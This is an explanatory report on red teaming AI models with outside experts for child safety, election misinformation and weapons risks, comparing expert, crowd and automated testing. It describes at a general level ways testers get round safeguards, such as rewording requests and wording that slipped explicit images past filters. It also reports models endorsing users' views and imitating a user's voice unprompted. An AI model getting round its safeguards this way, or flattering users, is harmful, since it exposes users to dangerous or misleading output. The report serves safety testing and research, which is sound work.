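# Testing AI models with outside experts for child safety, misinformation and national security risks

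## What red teaming is and who counts as an expert

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm so that its makers can find and fix the weakness. Developers of AI models use it before and after release to learn whether a chatbot or image generator will do things it should not, and some governments run their own tests. Much of this work needs no special knowledge, but testing for some harms does. For those harms, developers and governments turn to outside experts, specialists who test a model but are not on the developer's staff, whether or not the developer pays them. Red teaming is called domain-specific when people who know one kind of harm design or carry out the tests.

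CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an essay from a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term "red teaming" to Cold War military simulations, in which a red team played the enemy and a blue team played the home side. Security professionals later used it for staged break-ins to buildings and computer networks, and the AI industry borrowed it from them. AI red teamers mostly type requests to a model, read its responses and reword the requests to get round its safeguards, and they seldom break into anything. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals or filters. Some security experts think this kind of testing is closer to stress-testing software than to red teaming in the older sense.

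The harms also changed, which is largely why outsiders are now involved. Traditional cyber red teams worry about damage to the organisation that owns the system, such as lost money or reputation, but an AI model can hurt people who have never dealt with its developer. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises cyber red teams that test AI systems to consult people from other fields, such as chemists or virologists on weapons and psychologists or sociologists on harm to mental health.

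There is no settled view on how adversarial red teaming has to be. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which would cover almost any organised test. Most participants at a December 2024 workshop on AI testing (summarised in CSET, 2025) agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, though some testers and researchers hold that nobody has to play the attacker. The disagreement matters in practice because a chatbot can give a harmful answer to an honest question.

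### Red teaming and measuring what a model can do

People often use "red teaming" to mean finding out what a model is capable of, which is a different activity. CSET found the boundary between the two particularly unclear, with testers and companies using the terms for them interchangeably. The two can produce different results for the same model. A model might contain a great deal of information about viruses but refuse to discuss them, which would reassure a red team probing its refusals but not someone measuring its knowledge. Another model might answer every question about viruses but get most of them wrong.

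What a test measures depends heavily on the version of the model that testers receive. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024) that an early version without safeguards can teach a developer about the model's underlying abilities, while the finished product shows whether the safeguards hold. Early versions are often harder to use, so testers may underrate what the model can do. CSET suggests that tests of safeguards should perhaps always include a version without them, so that testers can compare the two.

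A model's capability is usually measured with a benchmark, a standard set of tasks scored the same way for every model. Unlike a benchmark, red teamers can change their approach in response to the system they are testing, but their results are less consistent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of scientists, results can vary significantly with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model can use.

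A red team that gets harmful help out of a model has proved that the weakness exists, but a failed attempt proves little, because the team may have lacked time, access or the right idea. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities by AI scientists from several countries, therefore treats the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on the worst a model could do. It cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems that were already in use as products.

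### How Anthropic sorted the methods in 2024

*Challenges in red teaming AI systems*, published in June 2024 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the kinds of red teaming the company had tried. It remains a useful overview of the field at that time, and its terms still appear in discussions of expert testing.

Domain-specific work came first on the list and took three forms. The first was what Anthropic calls policy vulnerability testing, in which it tests its usage rules in depth with outside subject experts, on topics such as child safety, election integrity and radicalisation. The second, "frontier threats" red teaming, covered national security risks from cyberattacks, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The third covered languages and cultures. Most of Anthropic's testing was in English and from an American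 perspective, and as a partial remedy it had worked with Singaporean bodies on tests in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay.

In automated red teaming, one model writes requests likely to draw out unwanted behaviour. The developer then trains a model on the results so that it resists similar requests, and repeats the cycle as often as seems useful. Multimodal red teaming covers models that take in or produce images or sound as well as text. Open-ended red teaming is done by people with no particular specialism. Anthropic began this in 2022 with paid crowdworkers, who chose their own lines of attack. In 2023 it supplied a model to a public event at DEF CON, a hacker convention, where thousands of people of varied ages and backgrounds tried to make chatbots misbehave. Crowdwork, public events and automated tools may all be called general testing, as long as nobody involved brings specialist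 knowledge of the harm.

These categories overlap because Anthropic sorted them partly by who does the testing, partly by the tool and partly by the type of input. A child protection specialist who tests how a model responds to photographs is doing both domain-specific and multimodal work. Expert and automated testing can also be stages of the same project. Anthropic describes a sequence in which specialists first write down a threat in detail and probe the model by hand. They then standardise the requests that work, and a language model produces hundreds or thousands of variations on them. Anthropic had used this sequence for national security and elections.

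Most published research has since shifted to automated methods. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 works and counted 190 on automated methods and 38 exercises with human testers. This count probably understates human testing, because companies never write up much of it. Public events also continue, and Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported a $300,000 prize pot for one of them. Developers are also working more with outside evaluators, although Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found many open questions about the science and about how independent those evaluators are.

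### Three harms and the people who know them

Child safety, elections and weapons are the areas where the case for specialists is easiest to see, and they have little else in common.

In child safety, the plainest example is a sexual image of a child, known as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In many countries CSAM includes realistic images made by AI, and offenders are producing more of them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts search for such material, said in a statement that it had found more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the foundation's totals as 6,310 for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for 2025. These totals count what analysts found rather than what offenders made, and they do not show which models had weak safeguards. The relevant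 experts are child protection analysts and investigators, who see how offenders behave. Because making the material may be a crime, testers may have to use a proxy test, which substitutes something lawful and harmless.

A chatbot can do less obvious harm by telling a voter the wrong election rule. McQue (2026) reported on such errors for the American broadcaster NPR before the November 2026 midterms, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. A study of seven chatbots found that 13.9% of their answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR report. One chatbot gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. These errors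 can occur without anyone attacking the chatbot, and a tester from elsewhere could easily miss a wrong date that an election official who administers the deadline would notice.

The fear with weapons is that a model could help someone kill large numbers of people, and the evidence is more about what might happen than what has happened. Several developers report that their tests can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, and *Singapore Consensus 2026* says a major biological attack with AI assistance may be possible "within months or years". It also cites research in which leading models outperformed PhD-level experts at helping with virology laboratory protocols. Judging whether such help would matter to someone building a weapon takes a virologist, a chemist or, for nuclear questions, staff of a weapons laboratory. Anthropic expected much of the necessary expertise to be in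 government agencies.

There is no licence or common standard for who counts as an expert in this kind of testing. Some of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed stated no requirements for testers, while others used crowdworkers and other lay participants, or licensed professionals and security practitioners. The word "expert" also covers two different skills. Ahmad and colleagues count both people who know a subject and people who are good at attacking AI systems as possible outside testers. A skilled attacker may get a model to answer a question about a pathogen that it first refused, without knowing whether the answer is correct, while a virologist would know but might give up at the first refusal.

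### What an expert does in a test

"We tested the model with experts" can describe three quite different contributions.

An expert can help decide what to test. At OpenAI, internal teams generally set the first priorities, since they know the model and have seen the early results, and outside specialists then narrow or widen the list. Ahmad and colleagues recommend starting each area with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Someone who has spent years on the problem will probably answer that better than an engineer. One participant in *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming practitioners, argued that automated red teaming also needs specialists from different fields to supply the first problems and principles, because an automated tool has nothing to build on in a field where no data exist. The choice of what to test matters because instructions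 differ so much that two tests of one system for the same class of harm may have almost nothing in common. Among the instructions that Feffer and colleagues collected, some amount to an order to "make the AI behave badly", while others name a single risk and divide it into subcategories.

Experts can also do the testing themselves, writing the requests and following up on the answers. Their advantage is that they know what to ask next when a reply is vague or half right, as scientists did when they helped OpenAI examine how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments.

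The third role is judging the model's answers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Google, which asked specialists whether two versions of its Gemini system could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about CBRN risks. Experts used only in this way will catch errors that a lay reader would miss, but they have no opportunity to notice that an important question is missing. The paper also points to substantial disagreement among biosecurity specialists over how much risk AI adds, so a verdict may depend on whom the developer invited. Some exercises assign different people or models to write requests, judge answers and report findings. Readers of a test report therefore need to know which of these jobs the experts did, but developers do not always make this clear.

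### What each kind of evidence can prove

Claims about AI harms in these areas rest on several kinds of evidence, which are not interchangeable. Legal analysis can establish what testers may do and whether they have a safe harbour, a legal or contractual promise that good-faith testers will not face punishment, but it has no bearing on how a model behaves. Developers' own reports may be the only account of testing before release. The most important is the system card, which a company publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. These reports are fairly good evidence of the faults they disclose, since a company has little reason to invent one, but much weaker evidence that no others remain, because the company chose both the tests and what to publish. Vaccaro and colleagues find many such summaries too brief for anyone to repeat the work. Audits of public products,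 like the voting study, record what a chatbot told its testers on particular dates. Other people can repeat them, but outsiders usually cannot tell why an answer went wrong or what the model would do without its safeguards. Red teams typically stop once harmful content appears, and they rarely check what the same person could have done with a search engine. Controlled uplift trials make that kind of comparison by giving a model to one group of people, withholding it from a similar group and comparing their results. The difference, called uplift, is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other resources they have. Of these methods, only uplift trials can show that the model itself made the difference. However, researchers must use harmless substitute tasks for ethical reasons, and these may predict the real task poorly. A large trial can also take months,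 while developers keep releasing new models.

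## Why general testing can miss specialist harms

Crowdworkers, volunteers and automated tools find many faults in AI models, usually faster and more cheaply than specialists could. The argument for also using specialists is that general testing misses some of the worst harms, for four reasons. General testers may not know what real offenders do. They often cannot tell a correct answer from a merely plausible one. They may have no lawful access to the abuse material or state secrets that a realistic test would involve. They also tend to record whether the model refused, but the important question is whether its answer would help someone do harm.

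Each step could be right or wrong without the others, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### The argument step by step

A tester who plays an offender needs some idea of how offenders behave. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child protection organisation Thorn, warn that the requests red teams write may not reflect that behaviour. Offenders also work together to get round safeguards, so their methods change. The paper does not measure the mismatch, which would be hard to do, so their warning rests on the judgement of people who work in the field. Kale and colleagues add that AI companies have some of the relevant knowledge themselves, because they can see how offenders misuse their products in a way that nobody else can.

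A tester who can get a model to answer may not be able to judge whether the answer is accurate or harmful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *What Counts as Attack Success?* when they labelled 1,040 model responses as successful attacks or not. An annotator who could program was able to judge whether a piece of code would work, but the same person might find an invented historical claim about an unfamiliar country plausible. A tester may therefore raise the alarm over a weapon recipe that is nonsense, or pass a wrong voter registration deadline. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes the same difficulty with an automated tool. Its developers would have preferred human evaluation, but for goals that were not in the tool's training, only someone with specialised expertise could say whether an output was really harmful, so they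 relied on automatic detectors.

General testers are not legally allowed to try to produce CSAM, and some facts needed to check answers about weapons are secret. Doing more general testing does not remove either restriction.

Many studies count refusals, probably partly because they are easy to count. Red-teaming papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 such papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm, while only five developed their own. Fourteen used software that looks for stock refusal phrases and treats any response without them as a success. If someone asks for fake news and the model replies with an obvious joke, this method records a harmful answer. Wan and colleagues separate two questions that such counts combine: whether the model did what the request asked, and whether the output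 could plausibly hurt anyone.

People also agree far more on whether a model refused than on how good its answer was. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), two annotators rated 50 responses on mental health. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.85 on whether the model had refused, 0.29 on whether the response was relevant and 0.20 on whether it had a sound basis in psychology. Results are similar for AI judges, which are language models used to grade other models' output. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that they agreed fairly stably on refusals of violent requests, but that their agreement on cultural sensitivity was particularly weak. A team that wants consistent numbers therefore has a reason to measure refusals, even if it cares about something else.

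### What 300 clean tests can show

Suppose a team asks a model 300 questions and gets no harmful answers. If the model's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.0099. If the failure rate were above roughly 1%, the team would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This 1% figure is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When no test fails, the bound is approximately three divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

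A rate of 1% is not especially reassuring for a popular product, since it would allow 10,000 harmful answers in every million such questions. The larger problem is that the bound applies only to the kind of question the team asked. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) shows how much this can matter. It tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that they complied with 14.7% of harmful requests about trafficking, 25.0% about elections and 85.7% about surveillance. A team that tested only trafficking would have badly underestimated how often the same models complied with harmful requests about surveillance. These figures measure compliance, as graded by another AI model, and do not show whether the answers were useful.

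The tests also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one request may be little more informative than a single test, because a model that refuses the first will probably refuse most of the rest. Attackers also do not pick questions at random, and one who keeps changing a request after each reply may have a much better than 1% chance of succeeding.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the graders recognise every failure. If they recognise only 60% of harmful answers, the upper bound on the true rate rises from about 1% to about 1.7%. If they cannot recognise the harm at all, 300 clean tests provide no evidence about the true rate. This is a reason to use specialists, because a larger sample does not help graders who cannot tell whether a laboratory protocol would work.

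A statistical bound on how often a model fails applies only to the kinds of failure that were tested. Ahmad and colleagues report that when OpenAI had people test the speech features of GPT-4o, the testers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Thousands more tests for dangerous text would not have revealed this.

### Crowdworkers in 2022

Anthropic's early work with crowdworkers is still one of the best-documented examples of general testing. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it say harmful things. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated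 their success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let the workers decide. The assistant used models of three sizes, each tested with four approaches to safety that ranged from almost nothing to training on human feedback. The workers did not know which version they had.

The testers produced 38,961 attacks and reported success about 35% of the time. The study found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other kinds showed no clear trend. It also found a wide variety of harmful output, from offensive language to subtler encouragement of lying and cheating.

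The number of attacks overstates how much ground they covered. About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of them. Since workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, some reused a template and changed a word or two each time. Reviewers labelled a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic and found discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and non-violent unethical behaviour most often. Child abuse, sexual exploitation and terrorism were less common. The instructions encouraged workers to choose topics they could tolerate, which was a reasonable way to protect them but may have led them away from the worst subjects. Nobody tried to get harmful computer code, although the models were trained partly on code. Anthropic's staff knew of at least one successful type of attack that was missing from the published data.

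Judging the results was harder still. Three reviewers looked at each sampled conversation, and agreement among them and the original worker was only 0.32 on a scale similar to kappa. Reducing the ratings to yes or no and leaving out the original worker raised it to 0.55. Some workers had asked the model for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues said they did not know whether those workers could evaluate the replies. They suggested that outside organisations with relevant expertise could do such testing.

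The study tested 2022 models, so its success rates are of historical interest only. Its account of the testers is less dated. They mostly tried the obvious topics and could not always judge the models' responses. However, the study had no group of experts for comparison, so it cannot show that specialists would have done better.

### The public event at DEF CON in 2023

The following year's public test at DEF CON involved many more people and a tighter set of tasks. According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models over two and a half days. They submitted 6,384 of these for grading, and the graders accepted 2,702 as successful. The models came from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to the organisers' Business Wire announcement, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than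 165,000 Messages*.

Participants chose from 21 challenges. The most popular was extracting a hidden credit card number, with 2,350 conversations, followed by getting the model to do a sum wrong, with 1,668. In the challenge closest to election testing, participants tried to get false information about the rights of US citizens, including anything that might change how someone votes. It drew 275 conversations, the second-lowest total. None of the challenges covered weapons or sexual images of children, which was sensible at a public event but means the results have no bearing on either.

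Four of the challenges on false claims also required that a participant's finding be verifiable on Wikipedia. This made grading fair and quick, but it excluded most of the errors that require a specialist to catch, such as a mistake about a county's postal ballot rule that has changed since the last election.

The event did produce findings that a small expert panel might have missed. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the official report's main conclusions. The most successful approaches were hard to distinguish from ordinary use, and a user who spoke with authority about a topic could lead a model to agree with something false. People who meant no harm might therefore get a wrong answer just by mentioning what they already believed. The event could not produce a failure rate for any one company's product because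 the data did not identify the developers, and because some had supplied research models with little safety training while others had supplied complete systems with extra filters.

The White House science office helped design the challenge. Writing for the office, Mislove (2023) concluded in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that outside red teaming could work at scale and that people with different backgrounds and expertise should test these systems continuously. These conclusions support both public and specialist testing.

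### Experts, crowds and machines compared

Neither of those exercises compared general testers with experts. Several 2026 studies did, mostly in mental health, where the material is legal to read and clinicians are easier to recruit than weapons scientists.

The clearest evidence that non-specialists can miss such harms comes from *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reply to 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, then looked for replies that endorsed the writer's own view of the situation. Such an endorsement can sound kind but make a quarrel or grievance worse. When two clinically trained raters both found one, a majority of lay raters caught it only 60% of the time. Lay raters were better at recognising when a reply contained no endorsement, getting 86% of those cases right. They also rated the replies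 about equally helpful whether the model had been told to act as a friend, which produced more endorsement, or as a therapist, which produced less.

The same study also found that two AI judges agreed substantially with the clinically trained raters, which qualifies the case for specialists. The judges still relied on expert input, because they followed a detailed scoring guide that the researchers had developed with a clinical psychologist. Once that guide existed, software could apply it to nearly 9,000 replies.

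Other comparisons are less favourable to AI judges. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge gave the same verdict as domain experts in 78% to 87% of cases, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. Two graders who call most answers harmful will often agree by chance. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four AI judges with human raters on 50 responses to medical questions that lacked some necessary information. The stricter clinician accepted 52% of the responses, and each AI judge accepted 14 to 32 percentage points more. Combining the judges made the verdicts more consistent but no closer to the clinicians'. However, one of the human raters accepted 70%, so how lenient the AI judges look depends partly on which human they are compared with.

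Experts can disagree sharply with one another. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses on eight factors using a shared scoring guide. Agreement ranged from about 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where researchers usually want at least 0.40, and it was lowest on suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had coherent but conflicting ideas of good care, rather than that they had been careless. They gave different weight to immediate safety, keeping the person engaged and cultural background. Averaging their ratings could therefore produce a score that none of them would defend.

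The experience of Microsoft's AI red team fits this mixed picture. The team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from that work, including that automation helps testers cover more of the possible risks and that people remain essential. The team's tool, PyRIT, generates requests, runs attacks and scores responses, and it can repeat an attack many times to estimate how often it succeeds. AI judges worked well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech or explicit sexual content, but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and CBRN. In several projects the team called in specialists because neither its own members nor a language model could assess the content. The paper gives no figures for how often the AI judges were wrong, and the models used are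 now old. Its account of automation's limits still carries some weight, because Microsoft has a strong interest in automation.

The evidence tends to favour automation for finding weaknesses, as opposed to judging answers. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users to defeat an AI system's defences across 30 puzzles. Users who automated at least some of their work eventually solved a puzzle 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. When people succeeded by hand, they were often faster, particularly on puzzles that needed a creative idea. The users chose their own methods, so those who automated may also have been more skilled or more persistent. Every puzzle also had an answer that the platform could check automatically, so the study did not test the judging of answers, which is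 where a chemist or an election official would be useful.

### The case that existing methods are enough

Someone could accept most of these findings and still doubt that specialists should have a large role. Kale and colleagues describe, but reject, a version of this view in which child safety needs stronger and more consistent use of the methods developers already have. Controlling training data, filtering content, adversarial testing and monitoring after release are also the main defences against disinformation and extremist material, and a company that applied them thoroughly everywhere might prevent more harm than one that brought in a few experts before each launch.

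Some technical evidence supports this. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones. A tester can discover that a model's safeguards weaken when a request arrives inside an image without knowing any virology, and fixing that weakness may protect against many kinds of misuse at once. Safeguards can also work in situations they were not trained for. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, refusals held up surprisingly well even though the later stages of training were only in English.

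*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that manual testing covers a small part of the possible requests and is hard to reproduce. Putting an upper bound of 0.1% on a model's failure rate takes about 3,000 tests without a failure for each kind of question. A panel of virologists won't write that many for every new version of a model, but a program can do so overnight and run the same tests again after each change.

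Experts are also scarce and expensive, and some have conflicts of interest. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of testing costs more than smaller organisations can afford, and that outside testers with research or business interests may gain an unfair advantage from early access. As models improve, fewer people will know enough to judge their most advanced answers, and Ahmad and colleagues expect automated methods to do some of the testing. Experts who trained in the same institutions may also overlook the same things. CSET points out that the organisers of an exercise have to predict which harms matter, and that this affects which testers they choose and which scenarios they assign. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers at DEF CON, argued in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* that public events bring in more varied perspectives than a typical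 professional red team.

Perhaps the most important objection is that the models now have much of the experts' knowledge. Leading systems have outperformed PhD-level experts at helping with virology protocols, and in the study by Chi and colleagues, the AI judges came much closer to the clinically trained raters than the crowd did. Much of the evidence against AI judges comes from models that developers have since replaced, such as GPT-4o, the 2024 model that Wan and colleagues used. If a current model knows more virology than most of the people a developer could hire, it may be a better grader as well as a cheaper one.

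A more cynical objection is that expert testing can be for show. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that look protective without protecting anyone. They were writing about red teaming in general, but listing distinguished specialists in a system card could also be security theater.

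### What remains of the argument

The complaint about counting refusals is largely about bad measurement, and researchers can fix much of that without hiring anyone. When Wan and colleagues ran eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 responses, the evaluators' agreement with human labels ranged from 0.21 to 0.81. The best was an AI judge with written criteria, and the worst was a moderation tool that flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. One evaluator rated Llama 2 as easier to attack than Llama 3 and another rated it as harder, while the human labels showed little difference. Clearer criteria would remove many such errors. For weapons, though, the criteria behind the human labels counted any response that gave steps as a success, even if the steps would not work. A computer scientist can apply that rule, but it doesn't show whether the answer would help anyone, which is what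 a developer or a government most needs to know.

The difficulty of telling correct answers from plausible ones is also still a reason to use specialists, but a narrower one, because it depends on how far a question has a factual answer. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed about what a good response to a suicidal person looks like, and adding more psychiatrists would not settle that. Their disagreement is no reason to doubt that a chemist can say whether a chemical procedure works, or that an election official can say when voter registration closes in a particular county. For factual questions like these, the main alternative to specialists is an AI judge, which is likely to do well where the facts are public and stable, and worse where they are local, recent or secret. A developer that relies on an AI judge also needs specialists to check a sample of its verdicts,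 because otherwise the developer cannot tell when the judge shares a mistake with the model it is grading.

Knowledge of how offenders behave can be written down and reused, so this step supports regular contact with investigators more than having them type every request. In a 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues gave an automated attacker 45 sets of instructions and recorded 22,500 attacks on five models. Instructions that named one very specific harm produced more successful attacks than moderately specific ones, which is encouraging for passing on expert knowledge in this way. But very broad instructions also outperformed moderately specific ones, and instructions that defined harm explicitly were associated with fewer successes. The experiment measured how often attacks worked, so it cannot show whether they resembled what a real offender would do. Feffer and colleagues also stress that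 instructions limit which harms an exercise can find. A tool given an investigator's description of last year's methods may test for them thoroughly but miss newer ones.

Better general methods help least with the problem of access. Kale and colleagues argue that existing methods are not enough because they assume testers can see and generate the material in question. Testers cannot lawfully do this with child abuse images, even if the test is automated. Expertise alone does not solve the problem, because in the United States even hotlines that may lawfully hold such images may not generate them to test a model. The access problem is therefore a reason to use testers with legal permission and, for weapons, security clearance, which most specialists lack.

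Experts can miss harms they don't think to test for, just as other testers can. A child protection analyst would probably have added topics that the 2022 crowdworkers avoided, but might never have thought to check whether a model would imitate a user's voice. Ganguli and colleagues suggested combining a planned list of harms with open-ended exploration, because people discover attacks that no list contains. Specialists can improve the list, and people who have never seen it can still help with the exploration.

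## How developers recruit outside experts and use their findings

Most of what the public knows about expert testing comes from the companies that arrange it. Their papers and blog posts can explain a procedure in detail and record real faults, but the developers choose which cases to publish. None of the accounts from OpenAI or Anthropic compares a model that experts tested with a similar one that they did not, so the accounts are good evidence of how the testing is done but weak evidence of how much difference it makes.

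### An engagement at OpenAI, from start to finish

OpenAI has used outside testers on its major models since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI runs these tests.

OpenAI starts with threat modelling, which means working out who might cause harm with the model and how. Staff look at early test results, topics that have previously caused trouble under the company's content rules, and how people will probably use the product. This determines whom OpenAI invites. For GPT-4, it prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, people who understood misleading pictures and biased portrayals were more useful. OpenAI also considers the testers' ages, genders, education, locations and languages.

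The way a company words a risk can determine which experts it looks for. Ahmad and colleagues list sample questions for each area of testing, and their question on elections is how a model might assist political strategy, for instance by writing campaign material or working out which voters to target. A researcher who studies propaganda could answer that well without knowing when voter registration closes in Michigan. The errors in the voting study that NPR reported came in response to sincere questions, and a tester who started from OpenAI's sample question might never have asked one. Ahmad and colleagues do say that testers should help shape the questions, so an election official could object if OpenAI had invited one.

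Ahmad and colleagues say outside experts can come from academic groups, firms that sell red teaming, or individuals, for whom they refer readers to OpenAI's Red Teaming Network. They do not explain how OpenAI vets individuals or chooses between them. In the same year, Anthropic asked policymakers to set up a certification process for organisations that do red teaming. Developers do some testing in-house because the law or the need to protect trade secrets can make outside testing impractical.

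OpenAI then has to decide which version of the model the testers will see. Ahmad and colleagues describe four options: a model with no safeguards, one with some (such as trained refusals), one that also has system-level safeguards (such as input and output filters), and the product as released. Only the last fully matches what the public gets, because it also includes account monitoring and enforcement of rules against users, but any fault testers find in it has already reached the public. Results from an early version arrive in time to be useful but may be out of date by launch, since the developer keeps changing the model. No version avoids both problems, so a test report that leaves out the version and the date is hard to interpret.

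Testers next receive instructions, which usually describe the model and its known limits, the safeguards in place, the risks that matter most and how to write up results. OpenAI tends to let testers explore freely when it is looking for unknown risks, while a more structured exercise fixes the topics and threats in advance. Testers with direct access through code can send large numbers of requests automatically, but this would be of little use to a child protection analyst who does not program. The ordinary consumer product is easier to use and closer to what users will experience. OpenAI has also used special platforms that show several answers side by side.

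Each tester records the requests, the responses, the type of harm, a severity rating and often the reasoning behind it. The reasoning may be the most valuable part of the record. Experts can rate the same answer very differently, as the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues did, and an engineer can learn little about what to fix from a "high risk" rating alone.

After testing, OpenAI staff compare the findings with the company's rules. Some outputs clearly break a rule. Where no rule applies, OpenAI has to decide whether to write one or change how the model behaves. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and developers may disagree about what is acceptable, and in this process the developer makes the final decision.

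Some findings lead directly to a fix. Outside testers found a category of wording that got sexually explicit images past the defences of a DALL-E system, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. But the next model may have the same fault, so OpenAI also tries to turn findings into tests it can rerun without the experts.

DALL-E 3 is the paper's fullest example. Open-ended testing had exposed gaps in how the system handled images likely to mislead, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more requests like the ones the testers had used. A language model passes each user's request on to DALL-E 3, so OpenAI also used GPT-4 to check that this model either refused a forbidden request or rewrote it well enough. OpenAI could then run the whole set of tests on every new version. Because GPT-4 both wrote the test requests and graded the responses, any blind spot it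 had could affect both. The paper gives no before-and-after figures for DALL-E 3, so readers can't judge how well the method worked.

OpenAI still tests models on requests that people devised. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model responded more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests taken from real use and from adversarial human red teaming. The red teamers could be staff, contractors or outside specialists, so it is difficult to say how much experts contributed to this improvement.

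### Policy vulnerability testing at Anthropic

OpenAI's process starts from what a new model might be able to do, while Anthropic bases its policy vulnerability testing on its usage rules, which list what customers may not do with Claude. Anthropic then checks whether the model and its safeguards uphold those rules.

In 2024, Anthropic named three of its partners for this work. Thorn, a child protection organisation, advised on child safety. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, worked on elections, and the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism worked on radicalisation. Anthropic has described the election work at length, but its 2024 overview does little more than name the other two partners. Any judgement of how policy vulnerability testing works in practice therefore rests mainly on the election work, where almost all the material is lawful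 to write about and most answers can be checked against an official source.

Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) divides the work into planning, testing and review. In planning, the company and its expert partners agree on which rules and kinds of misuse to examine. The experts then write questions and ask the model each one several times, starting with what an ordinary user might ask and moving on to deliberate attempts at misuse. They may also try the same questions on other companies' models. After each round, they meet Anthropic's staff to review the findings, look for gaps in the rules and decide what to fix first.

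Because testers start with ordinary questions, they can catch errors like those in the NPR report. Written rules give them something definite to compare an answer with, but they may overlook a harm that no rule mentions. The review meetings are partly meant to prevent this. After the election tests, Anthropic rewrote some of its rules, adding clearer bans on producing misinformation, interfering with elections and campaigning for particular candidates or parties.

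For testing across languages and cultures, local knowledge may matter more than professional expertise. In Singapore, Anthropic worked with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and the AI Verify Foundation. The project covered four languages and subjects that matter to Singaporean users. Anthropic presented it as an example of how public bodies can help people test AI systems in their own language, but gave no results and said it looked forward to its partners publishing more. Results would have been useful because there is little evidence on how well safeguards carry over between languages. Microsoft's encouraging results for Phi-3.5, for instance, did not cover Tamil or Malay.

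### The 2024 election tests

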